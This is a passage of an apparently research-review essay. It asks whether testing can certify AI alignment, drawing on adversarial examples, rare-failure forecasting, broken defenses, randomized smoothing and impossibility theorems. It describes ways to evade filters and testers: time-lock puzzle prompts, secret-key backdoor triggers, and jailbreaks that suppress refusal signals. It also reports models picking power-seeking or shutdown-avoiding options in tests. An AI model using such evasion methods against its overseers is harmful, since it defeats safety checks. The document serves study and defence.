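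Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks confidently assign each label to exponentially many pictures that no person would label that way. They propose that this causes adversarial examples. If the set of pictures a network labels "cat" extends in almost every direction, any photograph of a dog will be close to some part of it.

If the theory is right, networks with higher robust accuracy should have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, and random pictures should lie farther from those manifolds. Both patterns held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, which ranged from one with no robust accuracy to some of the most robust available. Even the best networks had manifolds with a dimension of about 250, far above the 10 of natural photographs. Nearly all the samples looked like noise to a person. A few samples from the most robust networks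 and the classes with the lowest dimension were recognizable as a horse, a dog or a deer.

The comparison is a correlation across networks that differ in many ways. Adversarial training could raise robust accuracy and shrink the manifolds without one causing the other. Testing for a cause would require lowering the dimension directly and checking whether robustness improves. The measure also describes how widely the samples spread, not how much of the space the set fills. An ordinary network becomes 90% confident after a slight change to the noise, so its samples remain almost as varied as the original noise.

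The measurements explain how a test can miss so many failures, even if the theory about their causes is wrong. The 10,000 natural photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set vary in about 20 dimensions, but the network gives confident answers across thousands of dimensions that those photographs don't cover.

### Patterns that predict the label but that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise from something true the network learned about the data, whereas the explanations so far attribute them to a failure to learn the right boundary. They call anything measurable in a picture a feature, such as how furry the animal looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, robust if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation, and non-robust if a perturbation can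 reverse the correlation. Training rewards a network only for accuracy, so the network will use a faint pattern in the pixels as readily as it uses the animal's ears.

Their main experiment tests whether such patterns carry real information:

1. They took the CIFAR-10 training pictures and chose a random new label for each.
2. They perturbed each picture slightly until an ordinary network gave it the new label.
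3. They stored the picture with that label. To a person, the result looked like a collection of mislabeled photographs, such as a clear picture of a dog marked "cat".
4. They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

If the perturbations had only exploited flaws in the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful and scored about 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes. It scored 63.3%, against 95.3% for a network trained on the original pictures. In a harder version, every picture of a given class had the same wrong label, so the features a person can see consistently predicted the wrong class. A network trained on these pictures still scored 43.7%.

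In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. A network trained on these images without adversarial training had good accuracy on unmodified images and some accuracy on adversarial ones. The vulnerability therefore comes at least partly from the data.

Their account also explains why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. Two networks trained on similar data will learn the same useful patterns, so a perturbation that reverses a pattern fools both. Of five network designs, those that learned most from the "mislabeled" pictures were also fooled most often by transferred adversarial examples.

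Not every adversarial example fits this explanation. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks and from which a new network can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of parameters. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the patterns are less alien than they sound, because they are small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

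Salvatore and colleagues object that reliance on particular features would not explain why robust networks have smaller perceptual manifolds overall. The objection isn't decisive, because a network that no longer responds to faint patterns would presumably also stop classifying noise as cats, which would shrink the manifold.

### What the explanations imply for alignment

The explanations can all be partly true, but they would call for different responses if the same thing happened with alignment.

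If hidden alignment failures resemble the errors on the spheres, a model would have learned roughly what its developers intend, with small errors on inputs that no test happened to include. More training data or a better-suited design could remove these errors, as they did for the simpler network. Such failures would be extremely rare in ordinary use, and there is no particular reason to expect the model's behavior in them to serve any purpose.

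Suppose instead that they resemble non-robust features. The model would then have learned a different rule that earns the same score. For example, a model trained on human ratings might learn to write answers that raters like, which on most questions are also the correct ones. More tests from the same source would not reveal this, because both rules pass them all. The evaluator would need cases in which the likable answer and the correct one differ, and writing them requires someone to suspect what the model has learned. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* blames this kind of failure on the test suite, which didn't imply the behavior people wanted, and not on the program.

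This second possibility is closer to what alignment researchers fear, and more data of the same kind would not fix it. It also weakens the common safeguard of using one model to check another. If both models were trained on similar data, they may have learned the same wrong rule, just as separately trained classifiers misclassify the same perturbed images.

If Salvatore and colleagues are right, there are exponentially many failures, so developers can't find and correct them one at a time. They would instead have to narrow what the model accepts as an example of a concept. Salvatore and colleagues call their result a "cautionary tale" for alignment because good behavior over all possible texts and images may be even harder to achieve than correct labels. They measured only pictures, so the extension to alignment is an analogy. For language models, they conjecture that a huge number of meaningless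 strings would lead to any given next word.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The limit of 3/n applies to tests that record only pass or fail. An evaluator who measures how close the system came to failing can learn more from the same number of tests.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a method of this kind. A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability p as the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. A model may refuse all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test, but p might be one in a hundred for some of them and one in a billion for others.

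The forecast uses the ten queries with the highest p. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for high scores

log(share of queries with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

This is a straight line on a graph. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to estimate the highest score among, say, 100,000 queries.

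They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% were that close. Some of the others were far off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they give developers false confidence.

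Jones and colleagues also applied the method to misaligned actions. They gave a model up to 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasting is important when no instructions in the test had made the model favor the bad option. In those cases, the method's forecast of the highest probability of that option in the larger set was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

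These results show that a small test can partly predict what happens in a large deployment. But they cover deployments at most a thousand times as large as the test, and Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift. The method also works only if the test includes near misses. If a model always misbehaved when a query contained one specific phrase and behaved perfectly otherwise, its elicitation probability would be practically zero on every query without the phrase. A line through the ten highest scores from those queries would not predict the misbehavior.

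In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center looked for methods that could use a model's internals to estimate how often such rare events occur. They used language models with one, two or four layers, which are tiny by current standards. As a stand-in for a failure, they chose an output token (a word or piece of a word) that the model ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They ran each model on more than four billion inputs to find the true rates. Each method then had to estimate those rates from about 65,000 runs, so few that plain sampling would almost always find nothing.

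One approach to estimating how often a rare event occurs, importance sampling, draws inputs from a source in which the event is more common and corrects for the difference. If the new source makes a triggering input 1,000 times as likely, each one found counts as a thousandth of an input. The other approach extrapolates from the model's internal numbers. Wu and Hilton split the model's final internal state on each run into two parts, assumed that the parts vary independently, and combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 runs into over four billion artificial final states.

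Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did better overall. But importance sampling works only if it finds inputs that trigger the event, so it fails where a search for adversarial examples would fail. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it might work even when nobody can find such an input.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models and added their own method, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If each of nine steps has a one-in-ten chance given the one before, all nine together have a one-in-a-billion chance, but the evaluator can estimate each step from a moderate number of samples. The method applies these steps to the model's internal states rather than to texts.

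The methods failed in different ways. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and so estimated exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation tended to overestimate, and more so for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's method was closer to the truth on average but less consistent from token to token, and some of its estimates were far too low. They traced those low estimates to the assumed distribution of internal states, which did not match the real one at its extremes. They advise choosing a method according to whether overestimating or underestimating would do more harm, and for a catastrophic risk that may mean preferring the one that overestimates.

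Researchers are now studying larger models and behavior that people would care about. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 study by Angell and colleagues, who altered a model's internal states to make harmful answers more common, then used importance sampling to estimate how often the unaltered model would give them. This took far fewer samples than repeatedly querying the unaltered model, but it estimates the risk for one given query, so testers must already have that query.

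*PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing realistic examples of a rare behavior, so that developers can study it before release. No training method from earlier work beat the simple baseline of sampling from the model until the behavior appears and then training a copy on those examples. That baseline works only if the behavior appears in an ordinary sample. If it never does, an evaluator has to extrapolate. Parulekar and Liu could discover where their extrapolation was wrong only because Wu and Hilton had already run the models four billion times.

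## Whether a harder search or a mathematical proof can close the gap

An evaluator who can't wait for rare failures to turn up can search for them. Finding a failure proves that it exists, but finding none is evidence of safety only to the extent that the search was good. Researchers who study image classifiers have overestimated their own searches many times, even though their problem is far simpler than alignment.

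### Defenses that passed their authors' tests

In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine defenses against adversarial examples that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. The papers reported good accuracy under attack. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obscuring the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel. The adversarial examples still existed, but attackers could no longer find them with the usual search.

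If a defense rounds every pixel value before the network reads it, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. An attacker can get past this by computing the gradient as if the rounding were absent. With similar adjustments, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of the seven defenses completely and the other partly.

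By 2020, researchers knew to design an attack for each defense instead of running a standard one. Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues picked thirteen recent defenses whose creators had tried to do this, and broke them all. They chose the thirteen as instructive examples, so the result doesn't measure what share of defenses fail. But Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues conclude in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) that later evaluations showed most of the past decade's heuristic defenses were flawed. The evaluators often used attack methods that already existed when the defenses came out.

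Carlini demonstrates one such failure in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. The defense had appeared at a top computer security conference, and its classifier got 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right. Carlini ran the defense paper's own attack, which uses the gradient to move the pixels in the direction that should raise the loss. Accuracy rose to 100% on the pictures tried. When Carlini changed one character of the code so that the attack moved the pixels the opposite way, accuracy fell to 5%.

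The classifier was the same in both tests, but an evaluator who saw only the first would have reported perfect robustness. Testers who try and fail to provoke bad behavior in a language model likewise can't tell whether the model is robust or their search was too weak. They usually don't get a warning as clear as an attack that improves the score.

### How far the best defenses have come

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public ranking meant to exclude unreliable results. They test models with AutoAttack, accept stronger attacks from anyone, and list the lowest known robust accuracy for each model. They exclude defenses that spoil the gradient or behave randomly, unless they come with a provable guarantee. The record among the CIFAR-10 models they make available has changed as follows.

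| Year | Best robust accuracy so far | Clean accuracy of that model |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2022 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

Bunzel found no CIFAR-10 entry on the leaderboard from after 2024. (Bunzel's figure of 75.28% for the most robust model is higher than the 73.10% in RobustBench's own table.) On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, the best model has a clean accuracy of 78.62% and a robust accuracy of 59.68% when attacks can change each pixel value by at most half as much as on CIFAR-10. An ordinary model's robust accuracy is 0.00%, as it is on CIFAR-10.

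Carlini recalls that the trend in 2020 looked steady enough to predict about 90% accuracy under attack within a few years. Accuracy instead leveled off until 2022, although researchers had written some nine thousand papers on the subject, and rose slightly over the next two years. The best defense still misclassifies about a fifth of the pictures it would otherwise get right when they are altered in ways a person would ignore.

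*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.63% on CIFAR-10, for a network that behaves partly at random, using a version of AutoAttack adapted to randomness. RobustBench excludes such networks because randomness often hinders the attack without removing the adversarial examples. The figure may hold up, but the field's history is a reason to wait until outside researchers have attacked the network.

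Robust accuracy also covers only one kind of change. In a small demonstration on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues found that an ordinary network got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained networks got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training helps on average across the kinds of damage in the collection these pictures came from, but training against the failures a search can find may make other failures more common.

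### Why a failed search says less about a language model

Attacking an image classifier is easy in principle. The loss function defines success, the pixels can change in tiny steps, and the gradient shows which direction to change them. Carlini says in the same talk that two days are enough to find out whether an image defense works, and doubts that anyone can do this for a language model.

The target is harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. A program can check whether a label is wrong, but no known formula exactly determines whether an answer amounts to dangerous instructions. Attackers instead try to raise a substitute, such as the probability that the model's answer begins by agreeing to help. If they fail to raise it, some other request might still work. Text also consists of separate words, so a search can't change it in tiny steps as it can a pixel's value.

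Schwinn and colleagues add that researchers lose a useful check on their attacks when they move from images to language models. An attacker allowed to change an image without limit can replace it with another image, so an attack that still fails must be faulty. As of early 2025, automatic attacks on language models often failed even against undefended models that people could break by hand, so a failed automatic attack was weak evidence that a model was robust. Language models also do much of the scoring, and some are barely more accurate than guessing. Researchers have already broken several language-model defenses that looked robust at first.

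Carlini agreed that text might be easier to defend than pictures, because there are far fewer possible inputs, but worried that nobody would be able to tell whether it was. Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first.

Carlini also argues that a failed attack can be reassuring, because if someone trying to make a model deceive its users can't do it, the model won't start deceiving them by chance. This holds when the adversary searches better than chance, but the attack that raised accuracy to 100% searched worse than chance.

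### An attempt to train one failure away

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to make one kind of failure as rare as it could. It chose a failure that ordinary readers can recognize. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one, in which no character may be physically harmed. A second model, the classifier, scores each proposed sentence and blocks it if someone seems to get hurt. The "catastrophe" is an injury that the classifier lets through.

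They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labeled snippets, mostly of fan fiction with machine-written endings. Then they attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each:

1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier scored as safe.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these, and the researchers kept the versions that still got through.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

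Ziegler and colleagues also set the filter to block any sentence that scored above about 0.2%, which was strict enough to block about a quarter of harmless snippets. In this task, raters still liked the sentences that passed about as much as unfiltered ones.

| Measurement | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
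| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in an ordinary random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The search revealed a difference between the two classifiers that random testing missed. But search time doesn't measure the failure rate, so twice the time doesn't mean half as many failures. Even after training, a contractor with the tool needed less than half an hour to find a failure.

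The remaining failures tended to be milder. In a sample, the worst failure against the original classifier implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst against the final classifier implied only that a character's father had died earlier. But one researcher graded just ten snippets per classifier, and the contractors drifted toward borderline cases as the task got harder. When the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers, they found failures with direct injuries, so part of the apparent improvement came from who was searching.

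Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. This suggests that most of the remaining failures had been there from the start. That is mildly encouraging, because training that removes failures without creating new ones can make steady progress. If more rounds kept doubling the search time, which nobody has shown, finding one failure would take a full working year after about twelve more doublings.

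The experiment also assumes that someone can recognize a catastrophe in any example the search finds. Contractors can recognize a broken arm in a story, but they would find it much harder to spot a catastrophe in a business plan or a piece of code written to look harmless.

### A certificate built from samples

Randomized smoothing uses only samples and a theorem, and it can come very close to proving that no small perturbation of a picture will cause a failure. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019.

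The evaluator makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, and has the network label them all. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the winning label, and p is above one half, then no perturbation shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

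can change the answer. As in the formula for the spheres, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes.

The theorem works because moving the picture by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, and the old and new clouds overlap. Whatever the network does, a label with share p in the old cloud has a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) in the new one, where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. With σ at 0.25 and p at 99%, a perturbation of length 0.3 can reduce the share to no less than 87%. At length 0.58, the share could fall to 50%, and another label might become the most common.

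The evaluator can't observe p directly, so they use the copies to estimate a lower bound on it, much as they could use a run of tests without failures to put an upper bound on a failure rate. The table shows the best case for a CIFAR-10 picture, in which every copy gets the same label. It assumes σ of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 99.9% confidence in each certificate.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Certified radius R | Equivalent change to every pixel value, out of 255 |
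|---|---|---|
| 66 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 688 | 0.58 | 2.7 |
| 6,905 | 0.77 | 3.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 4.4 |
| about 4 trillion | 1.74 | 8.0 |

With 688 runs, the evaluator can guarantee the answer for infinitely many pictures. A finite number of tests can therefore certify behavior on an unlimited number of inputs if a theorem connects the tested inputs to the others. Here, averaging over noise provides that connection because it prevents the smoothed answer from changing abruptly.

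The last row covers the usual CIFAR-10 cap. It requires running the network 4 trillion times for one picture, which no one can do. Doubling σ to 0.5 would reduce the number of runs to about 27,000, but that much noise obscures the picture, so the network is less likely to give the same answer on nearly every copy.

The certificate also has major limits. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same within the certified region, and that answer may be wrong. It applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the original network, so the operator has to run many noisy copies of every picture in use. The certified region is also tiny. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of ImageNet photographs. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers of a standard photograph, alters each number by a third of the smallest step an image file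 can record. A slight rotation of the picture would usually fall outside the region.

Schwinn and colleagues report that most certification methods either don't scale to large datasets or need far more computation, and that language models make both problems worse. Language also lacks a suitable measure of distance. Two slightly different pictures show the same thing and should get the same label, but adding the word "not" to an instruction is also a tiny edit, and a good model should respond to it. Two requests with no words in common may deserve the same refusal. A smoothing certificate for alignment would need a measure of distance under which nearby situations call for the same conduct, and it still would not cover situations far from those tested.

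### What the impossibility theorems assume

A proof can also work from the network's parameters, without any samples. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

These networks consist of units that either pass on their input or output zero. For any fixed choice of which units are on, the network is linear and the property is easy to check. But 300 units have about 2 × 10^90 on-off patterns, and in the worst case a proof has to deal with a large share of them. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Bergsträßer and colleagues that places the same kind of question in an even harder complexity class for one simplified version of the transformer, the design behind language models.

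Katz and colleagues then verified real networks of that size, each with 300 such units, from a collision-avoidance system for drones. They proved, for example, that most of these networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. A worst-case theorem rules out a fast method that works for every network, but a proof may still be possible for the particular network a developer has built, especially if the developer designed it to be easy to check.

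Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, combines several such results into a trilemma, arguing that a verification procedure can be any two of sound, general and tractable, but not all three. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system. A general one covers every possible input and accepts every aligned system. A tractable one has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

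Agarwal presents three independent barriers: a sound and general procedure can't be tractable, a sound and tractable one can't be general, and a general and tractable one can't be sound. These are logically equivalent, because each means that no procedure has all three properties. The paper thus gives three arguments for one conclusion, which holds if any one of them works.

The argument from computing time works, given the standard conjecture that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution. For language models, Agarwal replaces it with Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide such questions for every possible program. Applying the theorem requires idealized models with unlimited precision or unlimited room to reason, whereas a real model reads a limited amount of text. A thousand tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10^5,000 prompts. That is too many to check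 one by one, but because the number is finite, an algorithm could in principle answer the question.

The argument that a sound and tractable method cannot also be general is much weaker. It depends on the claim that two systems can respond identically to every possible input and still differ in alignment. Agarwal observes that swapping two units inside a network, together with their connections, changes the network's internal activity without changing any output. Agarwal holds that alignment depends on internal structure because structure determines how a system behaves when conditions change.

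But a change in conditions only changes which inputs arrive, so two systems that agree on every possible input will still agree after the change. Most of the evidence Agarwal cites concerns systems that agree only on their training or test data. In one example, a game-playing agent learned to run to the end of each level because the coin had always been there. It behaved like an agent that wanted the coin until the coin was somewhere else. This is good evidence that tests can miss a wrong goal, but it isn't evidence about systems that agree on every input.

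The claim also contradicts another of the theorem's assumptions, that alignment depends only on what a system computes and not on how its parameters are arranged. The full theorem requires both, but no definition of alignment can satisfy both. Part of the claim is defensible, because two networks that behave identically may respond differently to further training, and someone who thinks alignment is about motives may care how a system reached its answer. But neither point shows that it is impossible to certify a fixed system's behavior.

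Agarwal's remaining argument is that a tractable procedure can gather only finite evidence, and some misaligned system will match an aligned one on all of it. This is sound for a tester who can only submit inputs and observe outputs, provided that such a misaligned system always exists, as the threshold example discussed earlier assumes. It doesn't carry over to a verifier who can read the parameters and use them in a proof. For the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, adding up the sizes of the weights gives the furthest any permitted perturbation can move the score, so one short calculation covers every picture within the cap.

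Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that tolerating a few errors doesn't help. Yao takes a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables and considers a system that acts unsafely exactly on the inputs that make the formula false. If the formula is always true, the system never fails; otherwise, it fails on at least one of its 2^m possible inputs. A verifier who could tell these cases apart could solve a problem that is hard in the same sense as Katz's.

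This works only if the permitted error rate is below 2^−m, the rate that corresponds to a single bad input. The one-in-a-billion standard of high-stakes engineering is that low only for inputs of up to 29 bits, though Yao says it is for any sufficiently complex system. A 29-bit input has about 537 million possible values, few enough to try them all. For inputs of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, the proof covers only error rates below about 10^−301. One in a billion is far above that, and about three billion random tests without a failure could support a claim that the system meets it.

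Yao also argues that safe systems form a set of zero volume among all possible parameter settings, so training would never reach one. Yao reasons that a small change to the parameters of a system that is safe by some margin can make it unsafe. But the proof treats the margin as changing continuously, which means that such a system stays safe under every sufficiently small change, and the safe systems around it fill a volume. In Yao's own simulation of 50,000 random policies, 0.372%, or about 186, met the safety threshold.

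A third theorem in the paper correctly states that, for any finite set of tests, some possible system passes them all and fails catastrophically on another input, though Agarwal's twins show the same thing.

Many companies use a smaller, faster program to read each prompt and block dangerous ones before they reach the main model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter works. The proof hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which its maker can produce quickly but which takes anyone else a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish the prompt from harmless ones.

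The result assumes that such puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that the model solves the puzzles and follows the instructions it finds. Ball and colleagues concede that this model is contrived, but say that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million through the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. One case shows that this can happen, but not how often. Their theorem about filtering a model's outputs is even more artificial, because the proof defines harm in a way that no efficient program could detect. Sabotage and deception may or may not be that hard to detect.

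In another version of the proof, the model and the attacker share a secret key. A tester without the key would have practically no chance of finding a prompt that triggers the harmful behavior, however long the search. A gradient search, by contrast, finds ordinary adversarial examples in seconds. The theorem therefore limits what a search from outside can find, but it matters mainly when someone may have built the model to deceive its testers. The main result doesn't cover a filter that has access to the model's parameters or is as powerful as the model.

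### Guarantees over a stated range

Agarwal accepts that giving up any one of the three properties makes useful guarantees possible. An evaluator can spend more time on the proof, cover a limited range of inputs, or settle for a bound on how often the system fails. Agarwal refuses to call such a statistical bound a certificate, but it is one under the definition used here, as long as it states its range and assumptions. Much of the disagreement about whether certification is possible is over whether to call such bounds certificates.

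A developer can also give up some generality, because nobody needs a verifier that accepts every aligned system. Agarwal's ideal procedure must accept them all, but an aviation regulator may reject a safe design because its makers can't explain it. The worst-case theorems don't apply to a verifier that rejects everything it can't verify, though such a verifier is practical only if some useful AI system would pass.

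In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a program, called Guaranteed Safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

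The proposal is compatible with the theorems because it doesn't require a fast method that works for every system. Checking a finished proof is easy, even when finding it is extremely hard. Developers could therefore require the AI system, or another program, to supply a proof with each plan, and run only the plans whose proofs are valid. They wouldn't have to understand or trust whatever produced the proof.

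The difficulty moves to the world model and the specification. The drone networks took five numbers as input, and engineers could state in one line what the networks must never do. A world model for a general-purpose assistant would have to predict how people respond to its advice, and the specification would have to define which responses count as harm. A proof can't correct an error in either. If developers train the world model on data, it may have adversarial examples, and a search through many plans could find them, as Davis suggested for learned ratings of actions.

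## Whether misreading an input is evidence about a system's goals

The third premise extends the argument from image labels to alignment. An obvious objection is that misreading a picture is a different kind of failure from pursuing the wrong goal. Better information corrects a misreading, but it leaves a wrong goal unchanged and may help the system pursue it. For example, labeling the jars would stop a waiter from bringing salt for a guest's coffee because the jars look alike, but it wouldn't stop a waiter who does it out of spite, and would make the salt easier to find.

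Some failures are hard to classify as failures of either capability or alignment. The forum post *some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful* describes a hypothetical model that doesn't count a shooting as an injury. The model may not know that bullets injure people. It may know this but have wrongly inferred that its developers only care about blades, because nearly all its training examples involved swords and knives. Or it may know that they care about shootings and be indifferent. The post classifies ignorance about bullets as a capability failure and indifference as an alignment failure, but expresses uncertainty about how to classify the wrong inference. Telling the model that gunshot wounds count would correct that inference, but only if the model is trying to do what its developers want.

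### Three failures and what corrects them

The network labels the panda photograph correctly once the perturbation is removed, so its error looks like a simple misreading. But Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks use faint patterns that predict the label. If they are right, the network detected such a pattern correctly and applied a rule its developers never intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) cites this dispute to show how hard it is to separate a classifier's abilities from its aims.

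Langosco and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Their best-known agent plays CoinRun, a video game whose character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

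Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In slides about the experiment, they distinguish this from a failure of capability, which they illustrate by changing the contrast of the picture the agent sees. Restoring the contrast would correct that failure. When the coin is moved, the picture is already accurate and the coin is in plain view, so there is nothing in it to correct. The agent did go for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin.

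The agent had a wrong goal, judging by what corrects its behavior. But Langosco and colleagues write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position, and their measurements give mixed evidence. The agent has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is coming. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. This suggests the critic had never learned to treat the coin as important. But the actor missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin had some influence on its moves.

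The agent's actor and critic had also learned different things, the actor to move right and the critic to value the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the agent ran through it each of the 114 times it got there, although the critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall.

Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't settle whether the agent sees the coin. It considers the path τ that an agent takes and computes

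p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R).

Here p(τ | R) is the chance that an agent pursuing goal R would take that path, and η(R) is how plausible the goal was beforehand. If this sum exceeds the corresponding sum for fixed rules of behavior that pursue nothing, and the agent earns little reward, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, one agent walked reliably to the square where its goal had been during training, and the method gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was 6.7% for another agent, which had memorized a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The definition separates competent failures from incompetent ones, but an agent that can't detect the coin could take the same path as one that detects it but doesn't pursue it, and both would then get the same score.

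An assistant that refuses a harmful request in one wording and grants it in another may have misunderstood the second wording. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for signs of this by recording language models' internal states at the end of the user's request and again at the end of the whole prompt, just before the answer begins. The states at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to grant it, while the states just before the answer grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

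Zhao and colleagues then changed these signals directly. Strengthening the harm signal on a harmless request made the model respond that the request could cause harm. Strengthening the refusal signal tended to produce refusals but generally left the model's assessment of harm unchanged. Some rewordings that avoided a refusal weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harm signal in place. Giving the model more information about the harm would not have corrected those failures, because it already had that information.

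Other cases may be real misreadings. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from Qwen2's harm signal, and it correctly flagged 75% of the harmful requests that had succeeded through persuasion. For the other 25%, either the detector was wrong or the model had not registered the harm. *HARC* (2026) also finds separate signals for harm and refusal, and reports that training a model to couple them makes it safer. As with the coin, this remedy changes the model without changing the information it has.

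The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* concludes that successful jailbreaks are goal misgeneralization. Its author considers only obviously harmful requests, for which the training signal was clear and the model apparently knows the rule it is breaking. The author infers that the model must have learned something narrower than the rule, so it refuses only the kinds of request that training covered.

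A commenter objects that some users invent circumstances in which granting the request would be right. The assistant then has sound values but believes a lie. This is a misreading, because the assistant would refuse if it knew the truth. The commenter also argues that other prompts make the language model play a different character, so the usual assistant keeps its values but no longer writes the answer. The post's author replies that the safety of the model as a whole is what matters. A developer would also have to certify the whole model, because that is what users interact with.

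Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the coin experiment, proposes in *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks* that researchers divide such failures into two problems, cases where training never settled what the model should do and cases where the model's reasoning goes wrong. Pfau expects more data to steadily reduce the gaps in training, and the two problems to become more distinct as models become more capable.

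### Why incompetence looks like a poor route to catastrophe

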